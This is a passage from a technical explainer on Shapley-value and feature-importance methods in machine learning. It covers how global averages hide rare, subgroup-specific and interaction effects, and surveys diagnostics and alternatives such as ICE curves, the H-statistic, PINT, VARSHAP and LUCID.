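Lundberg and colleagues found such features in their model of the risk of death. When they plotted every person's attributions, many medical tests had a long tail to the right, made up of a few people whose results greatly increased their predicted risk. These tests can rank low in the bar chart and still be decisive for those few. The tails always pointed towards higher risk, and they take this to mean that there are many ways to die abnormally early when a measurement is out of range, but not many ways to live abnormally long.

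SHAP's *beeswarm plot* orders features by mean absolute value by default, which favours broad average impact over rare, large effects, as its documentation notes. To find features that matter greatly to individual people, the documentation suggests sorting by the largest absolute attribution instead. In the example above, that would put the rare condition first by 9.9 to 0.198. But a single odd case can then push a feature to the top.

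### Opposite patterns in two groups

Casalicchio and colleagues also simulated a case very close to the two-marker model. The outcome depended on two features, with weights of 11 and 1 when a third feature was 0 and the reverse when it was 1. They fitted a random forest to 10,000 cases and computed permutation importance on 100 test sets of 100 cases each. Overall, the two features were almost equally important, with the second scoring about 77, but within each group defined by the third feature, one was much more important than the other.

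| Permutation importance | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Third feature is 0 | 152.5 | 1.4 |
| Third feature is 1 | 1.3 | 151.5 |

This happens because the third feature interacts with the others and determines which of them the outcome follows. The score of 77 is the average of two very different numbers and describes neither group.

In the Boston data, the percentage of lower-status residents had an importance score of 32.0, compared with 15.6 for the number of rooms. Among areas where that percentage was below 10, the order reversed, with scores of 10.4 for the percentage and 29.6 for the number of rooms. Part of the drop from 32.0 to 10.4 comes from the method, because shuffling values within a narrower range harms the predictions less.

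*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) looks for subgroups in which a feature's importance differs most from its overall importance. In a data set on students, absences had almost no importance overall. But in one subgroup, defined mainly by whether a student's parents were together and whether the student lived in a rural neighbourhood, more absences were strongly associated with worse performance. A search for the most extreme subgroup will find some large gaps by chance, so a result like this needs confirming on new data.

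Differences between groups can also be modest. In the memory study, household income had a global score of 0.064 among women and 0.037 among men. Women made up 63% of the sample, so the weighted average is 0.054, the score Fletcher and colleagues report for everyone. That score is a little too low for women and a little too high for men.

### Why plotting every attribution is not enough

A beeswarm plot shows every attribution instead of only the mean. Each feature has a row with one dot per person, placed by the attribution and coloured by the feature's value. The plot reveals rare effects and the direction of effects, but in the two-marker model it cannot show which marker matters to which patient. Both markers have attributions of −3/4, −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 in equal shares, and high values of either marker have the positive attributions, so the two rows have the same dots in the same colours.

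The problem is clearer in a second model, where the risk score is the sum of both markers for carriers and 0 for non-carriers. The same Shapley calculation gives each marker an attribution of three quarters of its value for carriers and one quarter for non-carriers. The variant's attribution is a quarter of the markers' sum for carriers and minus a quarter of that sum for non-carriers. The table compares the sizes of the attributions in the two models.

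| Feature | Original model, carriers | Original model, non-carriers | Second model, carriers | Second model, non-carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Marker B | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Variant | 0 or 1/2 | 0 or 1/2 | 0 or 1/2 | 0 or 1/2 |

The two models have the same bar chart and the same beeswarm plot for all three features. But in the original model every patient needs exactly one of the two tests, while in the second carriers need both and non-carriers need neither. The plots show each column of the attribution table separately, so they don't show how the columns vary with each other and with carrier status, which is where the models differ.

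Plotting the attributions of marker B against carrier status distinguishes the two models. Carriers' attributions are close to zero in the original model and far from zero in the second. Lundberg and colleagues draw plots of this kind for blood pressure. Many people in their data had a systolic reading of 180, but the attributions for that reading varied widely. The spread shows that something else affects the attribution, but not what it is. Colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raises the model's predicted risk more in younger people.

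The variance of the attributions gives a numerical version of the same test. For any context $C$, such as carrier status, the variance of marker A's absolute attribution splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(|\phi_1|) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(|\phi_1| \mid C)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\,|\phi_1| \mid C\,]\big).$$

The first part is the variance within contexts, which measures how much attributions differ among patients in the same context. The second is the variance between contexts, which measures how much the contexts' average attributions differ. The absolute attribution of A is always 1/4 away from its mean of 1/2, so its variance is 1/16. If $C$ is carrier status, the absolute attribution is 3/4 for all carriers and 1/4 for all non-carriers. The variance within contexts is then 0 and the variance between them is 1/16, so carrier status explains all of the variation in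 the absolute attribution of A.

The split works only with the right context and the right quantity. If $C$ is the value of marker B, the average is 1/2 in both contexts, so the variance between them is 0. Signed attributions fail as well, because their variance is 5/16 but their mean is zero among both carriers and non-carriers, so none of that variance lies between the groups. The variant's absolute attribution also has a variance of 1/16, but no single feature accounts for any of it. One has to know both markers, because the variant matters only when they disagree. Real data sets offer many possible contexts, so analysts need a way to search them, such as splitting the data into regions.

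Another approach is to group patients by their whole rows of attributions. Lundberg and colleagues did this for the risk of death and found groups of people with similar risks for similar reasons. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) used clustering on simulated data and found two subgroups within a single class. One had a positive attribution for the first feature and a negative one for the second, and the other had the opposite signs. Averaging the signed attributions over the class would cancel much of both patterns. Clustering would also distinguish the clinic's two models, because large attributions for A occur with small ones for B only in the original. The analyst would still have to work out that the clusters differ by carrier status.

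### Four rankings of the same model

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of how people use these summaries. It reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with ten people who built machine learning models in fields such as medicine, finance and retail and had experience with explanation tools. All ten used rankings by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work, although some knew that such rankings can miss rare but influential features.

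Seven of the ten participants came back for a second interview of about an hour. Okeson and colleagues first showed them a notebook with a model, a bar chart of mean absolute attributions, a beeswarm plot and a scatter plot for each feature. The researchers asked what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it. The researchers then showed them a second notebook with three more rankings and asked again.

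The new rankings summarized the same attributions in different ways. The range is the largest attribution minus the smallest, so it picks out features that matter greatly for at least one person's prediction. The typical range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out the most extreme cases. The last ranking uses the share of people for whom a feature has one of the three largest attributions.

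Four participants saw a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain had the third-highest mean absolute attribution, 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean and second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. The other three participants saw a model of the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range in that model, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range, so a few outliers may explain the red cell count's large range.

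The extra rankings made participants less sure of their conclusions from the first notebook. One said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Five of the seven planned to investigate features on which the rankings disagreed. One of them traced capital gain's high rank to outliers, and another found a group of patients with an implausible diastolic blood pressure below 20. Others instead tried to merge the four rankings into a single list.

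Most of the participants' concerns were about time, and one said that people under pressure in industry might not look at the other rankings. The study is small, and everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the new doubt may have come from answering the same questions twice. Still, the first notebook also included the beeswarm plots, and they did not prevent overconfidence.

Most of these summaries still produce a tie in the two-marker model. Both markers have a range of 3/2, and with only three features, every feature is in the top three. Counting how often each feature comes first is more informative. Marker A has the largest attribution for half of the patients and marker B for the other half, whereas in a model that averages the two markers they would tie for every patient. The count shows that the model relies on different markers for different patients, but it does not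 identify which patients rely on which marker.

### From the population to the person

Okeson and colleagues warn that drawing conclusions about individuals from a single summary statistic can lead to an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern in a group also holds for its members. The name comes from ecological studies in epidemiology, which compare whole populations. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* traces the mathematics to a 1950 paper by Robinson. The row and column totals of a table do not determine the numbers inside it. For example, if 50 of a town's 100 people smoke and 50 are ill, every smoker could be ill, or none could be.

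A global score is the mean of the absolute attributions in one column of the attribution table. In the two-marker model, the score for A is 1/2, but no patient has an absolute attribution of 1/2. The patients fall into two clusters on either side of the mean, so a clinician who uses it as the next patient's absolute attribution will always be wrong.

Psychologists have the same problem with averages over people. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives the example of mood disorders, which are associated on average with higher levels of the hormone cortisol. When researchers followed 30 people individually, the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an analysis of six samples in which more fearful people were also more avoidant. Within individuals the link varied, and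 a small share of people were less avoidant when they felt more fear.

*Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, June 2026) looked for such differences in feature importance by following 24 students aged 18 to 21 for up to a year. Each day the students rated their mood and stress on a phone, which also recorded movement, location and use. The researchers condensed these records into 21 features and fitted a separate model for each student. The number of times a student unlocked the phone ranked among the top four predictors of happiness more often than any other feature, but for only half of the students. Mean signed attributions were close to zero, and for the four leading predictors of sadness they ranged from −0.001 to 0.002. Phanord and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the direction of the effects was inconsistent.

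The near-zero means are weak evidence for that, because signed attributions average about zero for any feature, including one that works the same way in everybody. Some of the variety in the rankings may also be noise. After cleaning, the study had 2,786 data points, or roughly 116 per student, and by one measure of accuracy the individual models predicted worse than guessing each student's mean. Pure noise would put a given feature in the top four for about 19% of students, but phone unlocks were in the top four for 50%, which suggests that some students do share a pattern.

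The group models did no better for individuals. A model explained essentially none of the variation in ratings from students who were not in its training data. Adding each student's identity improved the model's accuracy, but mostly because it could then learn that student's usual mood. The behavioural features added little.

### What averages are good for

Averages are still the right answer to some questions. If the clinic had to stop testing one of the markers for everybody, it would lose the same accuracy whichever one it dropped, as the tied bars correctly indicate. Averages are also compact, and Okeson and colleagues point out that nobody can compare separate plots for hundreds or thousands of features.

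People often use global scores to find features that a model can do without. Absolute values cannot cancel, so an average of zero means that every individual attribution is zero. Even then, dropping the feature may not be safe, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They constructed a function of two features, with all the real data points on a ring. The first feature's attribution is zero everywhere on the ring, although the function clearly depends on it. Marginal replacement also evaluates the function off the ring, and they chose its values there to hide the dependence.

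The fix is to shuffle every column of the data independently before computing the attributions, so that the average also covers the artificial cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature scores at most $\varepsilon$ on the shuffled data, then some function without that feature has a mean squared difference from the model below $d^2\varepsilon$. With 10 features and a score of 0.001, this bound is 0.1, which still allows a typical difference of about 0.3. The bound also applies only to the average, so a feature that is decisive for a small group could still get a low score.

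Averages also make statistical inference possible. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) defines a Shapley-based importance for a whole population and for any subgroup. For a subgroup of one person, this importance is an ordinary attribution if both use the same measure of prediction. The paper concludes that valid inference in that case "appears difficult, if not impossible".

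Sometimes the average fairly describes the groups within it. Fletcher and colleagues expected the ranking of risk factors for poor memory to differ between men and women and between Asian, Black, Hispanic and White participants, but leaving aside age, sex and ethnicity, it stayed roughly the same. Education came first in every group, followed by income and volunteering, while smoking, head injuries and heavy drinking came last. Some scores differed in size, with income 1.7 times as important for women as for men and education 1.5 times as important for Hispanic participants as for the others. A health department planning a programme for the whole population could reasonably use the single ranking. However, Fletcher and colleagues computed all of these scores from one model trained on everybody, which may have hidden differences that would have appeared in separate models for each group.

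## Why relevance depends on context: interactions between features

The clinic's two markers tie in every global score because the model contains interactions. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give the usual definition: two features interact if the effect of changing one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. For a smooth function of numeric features, this means that the mixed second derivative is not zero everywhere:

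$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f(X)}{\partial X_j\,\partial X_k}\right)^2\right] > 0.$$

Raising marker A from low to high adds 2 to a carrier's risk score and nothing to a non-carrier's, so marker A interacts with the gene variant. Marker B also interacts with the variant. The two markers do not interact with each other, because for patients with the same carrier status, changing A has the same effect whatever the value of B.

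If a feature doesn't interact with any others, the model is the sum of a function of that feature alone and a function of the other features. The reliability of a global summary depends largely on how close the model is to this form.

### Main effects and interaction terms

Functional ANOVA writes any model as a sum of terms, one for each set of features:

$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + f_{1\dots p}(x).$$

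(ANOVA is short for analysis of variance, but this is not the classical test for differences between group means.) The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the average prediction, the terms with one feature are main effects, and the terms with two or more are interactions. To compute the term for a set $S$, take the expected prediction $v(S)$ from the Shapley formula and subtract the terms of all smaller sets inside $S$:

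$$f_S(x_S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x_T).$$

Each term is therefore what the features in $S$ reveal together beyond what smaller groups of them reveal.

For a carrier in the two-marker model, the expected prediction is $x_1/2$ if we know only marker A, and this is A's main effect. It is 0 if we know only the variant and $x_1$ if we know both, so the interaction term is $x_1 - x_1/2 - 0 = x_1/2$. The other terms are calculated in the same way.

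| Term | Carriers | Non-carriers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of A | $x_1/2$ | $x_1/2$ | 1/4 |
| Main effect of B | $x_2/2$ | $x_2/2$ | 1/4 |
| Main effect of the variant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with the variant | $x_1/2$ | $-x_1/2$ | 1/4 |
| B with the variant | $-x_2/2$ | $x_2/2$ | 1/4 |
| A with B, and all three together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main effects alone would give every patient the average of the two markers. The interaction terms correct this by doubling the weight of A and cancelling B for carriers, and doing the opposite for non-carriers.

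When the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, a result that *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) credits to Hoeffding and Stone. The variances of the terms then add up to the variance of the model. The clinic's risk score has a variance of 1, and half of that variance comes from interactions.

The decomposition also gives a shorter route to the Shapley value, which divides each term equally among the features in it:

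$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \ni j} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

A carrier's attribution for marker B is the marker's main effect plus half of the interaction term, or $x_2/2 - x_2/4 = x_2/4$. This is nonzero even though marker B cannot affect a carrier's score, because the interaction term fully cancels the main effect but the formula assigns half of the cancellation to the variant.

### Models without interactions

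Suppose that a model has only main effects, so that it is a constant plus one function per feature:

$$f(x) = c + h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_p(x_p).$$

With marginal replacement, the expected prediction when we know the features in $S$ is

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \notin S} \mathbb{E}[h_i(X_i)].$$

Learning feature $j$ replaces the average of $h_j$ with its value for this person and leaves everything else alone. The change is the same in every order, so averaging over the orders gives

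$$\phi_j(x) = h_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[h_j(X_j)].$$

The rule for linear models is the special case in which each $h_j$ is a straight line. The derivation doesn't assume independent features, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove this result in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* and show that conditional replacement gives the same result only when the features are independent. When they tested it with standard SHAP software, the attributions for a feature of a fitted additive model lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

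Under marginal replacement, a feature's attribution in a model without interactions depends on the feature's own value but not on context. Two people with the same blood pressure get the same attribution for it, whatever their ages. If their attributions differ, the model must contain an interaction.

One curve per feature then describes the model completely, up to a constant, but a mean absolute attribution reduces each curve to a single number and loses its shape. That number gives the size of every attribution only when the size is the same for everybody, as with a yes-or-no feature that exactly half of the population has.

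Additive models can be accurate enough to use. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model with boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four data sets. The additive model did fairly well, although a model with interactions was usually slightly better on the more complex data. The nearest-neighbour classifier tended to be less accurate than the additive model despite relying on far more interaction. A fitted model can therefore contain interactions that do not improve its accuracy.

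### Why importance measures disagree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use a small model to show what interactions do to importance scores:

$$f(X) = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4.$$

Here $X_1$ is standard normal, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and $X_4$ is normal with mean $X_3$ and variance 1. Suppose we know only $x_1$. Since $X_2$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the term $3x_1X_2$ averages zero, and knowing $x_1$ does not change the expected prediction. If we also know $X_2$, the effect of $X_1$ is $3x_1$ when $X_2$ is 1 and $-3x_1$ when $X_2$ is −1.

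Measures of importance differ in how they count interactions. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three ways. A pure effect is the change from learning a feature when nothing else is known, which leaves interactions out. A full effect is the change from learning the feature last, which includes every interaction that involves it. The Shapley value counts half of each two-way interaction, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

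The table shows the results of applying all three to the GRANITE model with marginal replacement. The last four columns give the mean absolute effect of each feature over the population.

| Interactions count | Effect of $X_1$ for one person | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (pure effect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Partly (Shapley value) | $1.5x_1x_2$ | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1 | 2.33 |
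| Fully (full effect) | $3x_1x_2$ | 2.39 | 2.39 | 1 | 2.33 |

$X_1$ and $X_2$ tie for last place on the first measure and for first place on the third, although the model and data are the same. $X_3$ and $X_4$, which have no interactions, have the same scores on all three.

*GRANITE* proves that, in general, two measures that use the same replacement and explain the same quantity differ by a weighted sum of interaction terms, so they must agree when there are no interactions. In the example, the model is additive once $X_2$ is fixed, so all three measures give the same value, $3x_1$ or $-3x_1$. This is why some algorithms split the data into regions with little interaction.

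The same reasoning explains the gene variant's scores in the clinic. The variant has no main effect and appears in two interaction terms, each with variance 1/4. LOCI measures only the pure effect, so the variant scores 0. SAGE counts half of each term and gives it 1/4, while LOCO counts both in full and gives it 1/2.

The pure and full effects both have a clear interpretation. The pure effect of $X_1$ shows that measuring it alone would be useless, and its full effect shows what we would lose by dropping it when we know the other features. The Shapley value is harder to interpret. For a person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the Shapley value of $X_1$ is 1.5, but replacing $x_1$ with its average would lower the prediction by 3. A model with a main effect of $1.5x_1$ and no interaction would give this person the same attribution, so we cannot tell from the Shapley value whether the feature's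 effect depends on context.

The choice between pure effects, Shapley values and full effects can even change the sign of an effect. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's positivity score for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative, but its Shapley value and full effect were positive because the word had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". In a model of Californian house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

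### One curve per person

A plot can show an interaction without requiring a choice of how to quantify it. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one person changes as the feature of interest varies and the other features stay fixed. The average of these curves is the partial dependence curve, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001.

In the GRANITE model, each person's curve for $X_1$ is a straight line with a slope of 3 or −3, and the partial dependence curve is flat. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) used a similar example to introduce ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. They generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose with $X_2$ when $X_3$ was positive and fell with $X_2$ otherwise, then fitted a boosted tree model. The partial dependence curve suggested that $X_2$ was not meaningfully related to the prediction, but the ICE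 curves showed two clear groups, one rising and one falling.

If a feature has no interactions, its ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. These height differences can make the shapes hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues suggest subtracting each curve's value at a chosen point, such as the feature's minimum, to make all the curves start from zero. They also plot the slopes of the curves, which coincide in a single line when there is no interaction.

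Goldstein and colleagues applied these plots to a random forest that predicted house prices in areas of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline, but the centred curves fanned out, and interactions created differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. The slopes were close to zero for ages below about 60 and diverged above that. When they coloured the curves by the number of rooms, greater age was associated with higher predicted prices in areas with larger homes and lower predicted prices in areas with smaller homes.

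The colouring worked because it used the right second feature. ICE curves show that a feature interacts with another, but not which one, and when the interactions are complex, no single colour scheme can separate the curves.

In a model without interactions, the partial dependence curve, shifted to average zero, equals the curve of marginal Shapley values. The gap between a model and its average curves therefore measures how much a global summary leaves out. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) compute this gap in *Effector* for a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 11 features. One curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance of the network's predictions, and separate curves for parts of the data raise this to 90.2%.

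Their software also reports two numbers per feature in units of the outcome. Importance is the spread of the average curve, and heterogeneity is the spread of individual effects around it. For the hour of the day, importance was 122 rentals and heterogeneity was 96. The average curve mixes working days, which have two commuting peaks, with days off, which have a single peak for leisure rides.

### Measuring and testing for interactions

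Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures the strength of an interaction. If two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence function is the sum of their separate ones, once all three are shifted to average zero. The H-statistic measures the failure of this equality as a share of the variance of the joint function:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(F_{jk} - F_j - F_k)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[F_{jk}^2\big]}.$$

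Here $F_{jk}$ is the joint function, $F_j$ and $F_k$ are the separate ones, and the averages run over the people in the data.

In the clinic's model, $H^2$ is 1/2 for either marker paired with the variant and 0 for the pair of markers. In the GRANITE model, it is 1 for $X_1$ and $X_2$, because they affect the prediction only through their interaction. Another version measures the interaction between one feature and all the others, and divides by the variance of the model's prediction. For $X_1$, this gives 9/22 (about 0.41).

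The pairwise version can be large for an interaction that hardly matters, because it measures the interaction as a share of the two features' joint effect, which may be very small. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model instead when looking only for influential interactions.

The H-statistic runs from 0 to 1, but Herbinger and colleagues point out that no accepted value marks a strong interaction. In their simulations, the outcome was $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2$, so only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interacted. The feature $x_3$ was a slightly noisy copy of $x_2$, and $x_4$ was unrelated to everything. In the fitted models, the H-statistic of $x_4$ was still above zero, and that of $x_3$ was high enough to count as an interaction under some thresholds.

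Friedman and Popescu had anticipated that chance would produce positive values, and proposed comparing each statistic with the values that arise when there are no interactions. One fits a model with main effects only. One then creates artificial outcomes by adding that model's shuffled errors to its predictions, fits the full model to them, and computes the statistic again. Repeating this many times shows how large $H$ becomes by chance.

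Herbinger and colleagues' permutation-based procedure, PINT, is simpler. It measures a feature's heterogeneity as the squared distance between individual effects, such as centred ICE curves, and their average, summed over people and over values of the feature. It then shuffles the outcome column, refits the model, and measures the heterogeneity again. Shuffling destroys the outcome's relationship with the features but preserves the correlations among the features. PINT repeats these steps, say, 100 times and flags the feature if its original heterogeneity exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

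A simulation tested PINT on 500 cases with four independent features and the outcome $\beta x_1x_2$ plus noise, repeating each setting 1,000 times. With no interaction ($\beta = 0$), PINT flagged each feature in about 5% of runs, as intended. As $\beta$ rose to 3, the detection rate for $x_1$ and $x_2$ approached 100%, and false alarms for the other two features fell to zero. This happened because the model learned to ignore the irrelevant features, whereas a model fitted to shuffled outcomes picks up random effects from all the features.

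PINT identifies which features interact, but not which features they interact with. On hourly bicycle rentals, it flagged only two of ten features, the hour and whether the day was a working day, so the pair is obvious. If it had flagged more, identifying the pairs would require a pairwise measure such as $H_{jk}$.

### Correlated features that seem to interact

Correlation is a relationship between features in the data, and interaction is a property of the function that uses them. Each can occur without the other, but there are two ways to mistake correlation for interaction.

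Conditional replacement can produce an interaction between features even when the model uses only one of them. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal features with correlation $r$. Knowing $x_2$ alone gives an expected prediction of $rx_2$, so $x_2$ has a main effect although the model ignores it. Knowing both features gives $x_1$, so the interaction term has to be $x_1 - x_1 - rx_2 = -rx_2$. The Shapley value of $x_1$ becomes $x_1 - rx_2/2$, which depends on $x_2$ even though the effect of changing $x_1$ does not. Marginal replacement gives no interaction term here, so comparing the two methods can help show whether an interaction comes from the model or from correlation between features.

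A spurious interaction can also arise while fitting the model, and no choice of replacement values can remove it. Friedman and Popescu note that when an outcome depends on one feature along a curve, a model can imitate the curve with an interaction between that feature and a close copy. For example, if $x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1$, then $x_1x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1^2$ for all the cases in the data. Both versions predict well, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy.

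In tree-based models, giving a bonus to splits on a feature that the same branch has already used discourages interactions between features. The recommended bonus is the largest one that does not make the predictions worse.

PINT gives some protection against spurious interactions because the models for shuffled outcomes are fitted to the same correlated features. In the simulation with the noisy copy, it never flagged $x_3$ and almost always flagged $x_1$ and $x_2$. But Herbinger and colleagues also constructed a case in which it fails. The outcome was $\beta x_1 e^{x_2}$ plus noise, and $x_3$ was almost exactly $e^{x_2}$. A model can fit these data more easily with the product $x_1x_3$ than with the true formula, and PINT's false alarm rate for $x_3$ exceeded 5%. The comparison with shuffled outcomes cannot correct for this, because shuffling removes the pattern that leads the model to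 use $x_3$. The interaction PINT detects between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is in the fitted model, but not in the formula that generated the outcome.

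## Importance with the individual's context held fixed

In the clinic's model, reading each person's own attributions instead of averaging over people only partly shows which features matter in that person's context. A carrier's risk score equals marker A, and no value of marker B could change it, yet the carrier's Shapley value for marker B is a quarter of marker B's value. Correlation can't be the cause, because the features are independent, so marginal and conditional replacement give the same answer.

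### How other people's contexts enter one person's attribution

Marker B gets its credit from the half of the feature orderings that reveal it before the gene variant, when the patient's carrier status is still unknown.

The size of this leak depends on how common the other kind of patient is. Suppose that a share $q$ of patients are carriers. Learning B before the variant then moves the expected prediction by $(1-q)x_2$, and a carrier's attributions for the two markers are

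$$\phi_1 = \frac{1+q}{2}\,x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1-q}{2}\,x_2.$$

With $q = 1/2$, these shares are the familiar three quarters and one quarter. The rarer a patient's context is, the less the attribution reflects it. If only 10% of patients were carriers, a carrier's shares would be 0.55 for marker A and 0.45 for marker B, and at 1% they would be 0.505 and 0.495. A non-carrier's shares at 1% would be 0.005 and 0.995, which is almost exactly right.

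Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove a general version for models that are linear within each of several regions. Their theorem assumes independent features and box-shaped regions, where each feature lies within some interval, as in a decision tree with a linear formula in every leaf. The Shapley value of a feature for a given person is a sum over all the regions, although ideally it would depend only on the formula for that person's own region.

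Each region contributes two parts to the feature's attribution. One is the credit the feature gets for making it more or less likely that the person belongs to the region. The other is the feature's slope in that region, times the gap between the person's value and the feature's average there, times a weight. The weight is the probability that the person is in the region given the features revealed so far, averaged over the orders in which features are revealed. If the person is not in the region, this probability drops to zero once we reveal a feature that rules the region out. Until then it is usually positive, so that region's slopes still affect the person's attribution.

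As a result, a feature can receive credit even if it has no slope in the person's own region and does not help define any region's boundary. Marker B is such a feature for carriers. Amoukou and Brunel extend the point to neural networks with piecewise linear activations, which also divide the input space into linear regions. Those regions usually have slanted boundaries, so the exact formula does not cover them, but the reason for the leak is the same. Their remedy, R-LOCO, computes LOCO scores within regions of the data.

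### The choice of baseline

This criticism has a good reply. The attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so Kumar and colleagues read them as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" The average prediction depends on everyone, including non-carriers, so any explanation of why a carrier's prediction differs from it has to involve marker B. On this reading, the attribution for B is correct, but it is a mistake to use it to measure what the carrier's own score depends on.

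*The Explanation Game*, discussed below, compares an individual with one other person at a time, filling in unknown features with that person's values, and shows that the average of these comparisons is the usual attribution. For example, suppose a carrier has A high and B low, and her score is +1. If we compare her with another carrier, marker B gets 0. If we compare her with a non-carrier whose markers are both high and whose score is also +1, marker A gets 0, marker B gets −1 and the variant gets +1. Her low B would have reduced her score if she had lacked the variant, and the variant prevented that. All of marker B's attribution therefore comes from comparisons with non-carriers.

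The average prediction can also be an odd baseline because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, there may be no possible case whose prediction equals it. In the clinic every score is +1 or −1 and the average is 0, so a carrier's attributions explain how her score differs from one that no patient can have.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who wants the explanation should deliberately choose the comparison group, and that existing methods give different results because each uses a different group. If we compare a carrier only with other carriers, marker A gets $x_1$ and marker B gets 0. The variant also gets 0, since everyone in the group has it. This removes the leak, but we had to know that carrier status was the context that mattered.

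Another option is to compute the attribution using people who resemble the individual. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) notes that both marginal and conditional Shapley values normally use the whole population, and proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which uses a local one. The analyst then has to decide who counts as a neighbour. A definition that gave carrier status little weight would mix carriers and non-carriers again.

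### Small changes around one person

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a patient's attributions can change when the outcome changes only for patients far away in the data. It simulated three groups of patients, A, B and C, with 1,000, 5,000 and 5,000 members. In one data set the outcome was $x_1 + 0.2x_2$ for everyone. In another, group C instead followed $x_1 - 0.05x_1x_2$. For a patient at the centre of group A, where nothing had changed, SHAP's attribution for $x_1$ was higher in the second data set, and its attribution for $x_2$ went from positive to negative. The same happened when the true formulas replaced the trained neural networks, so fitting errors were not responsible.

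Gajewski and colleagues call this an inherent flaw in SHAP. The reply about baselines applies here too, because the outcomes of 5,000 patients had changed, which changed the average and the patient's difference from it. But a clinician who wants to know how this patient's own measurements affect the prediction would find the sign change misleading.

Their alternative, VARSHAP, keeps the Shapley weights but changes the quantity being divided and the source of the replacement values. It draws replacements from a normal distribution centred on the patient's own values and divides the resulting variance in the model's output among the features. A feature's importance is the reduction in variance from fixing it at its true value, averaged over the orders in which features can be fixed. Gajewski and colleagues prove that squared deviation, and hence variance, is the only measure of spread that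 meets their axioms, chiefly that the importance of independent sources of variation should add up.

For a linear model with independent noise, the size of each VARSHAP score is the feature's squared weight times the variance of its noise. With equal noise, $x_1$ is 25 times as important as $x_2$ in $x_1 + 0.2x_2$, though its weight is five times as large. Because VARSHAP measures only spread, its scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

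Gajewski and colleagues compared VARSHAP with KernelSHAP, a sampling method for approximating SHAP on any model, and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions for artificial cases near the individual. They tested eight configurations on three data sets with a range of quality measures. VARSHAP's average rank was between 3.39 and 3.64 (lower is better), compared with 3.74 for KernelSHAP using real data as its baseline and 5.51 to 5.81 for LIME. VARSHAP did best on stability and conciseness, but its overall lead over KernelSHAP was slight because KernelSHAP often did better on whether the highlighted features drive the prediction.

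The weak point is the noise, which is independent across features and so ignores correlations. Adding it to a yes-or-no feature such as carrier status produces values like 0.8 that no patient has. The width of the noise also determines how local the result is. With enough noise, some noisy copies of a patient near a boundary cross it, and features from the other side receive credit again.

### Replacing one feature and keeping the rest

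Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, avoid the leak by never treating the other features as unknown. LUCID stands for Local Understanding of Covariate Importance with conditional Density estimation. It replaces one feature with values that are plausible given everything else about the person, and averages the squared change in the prediction:

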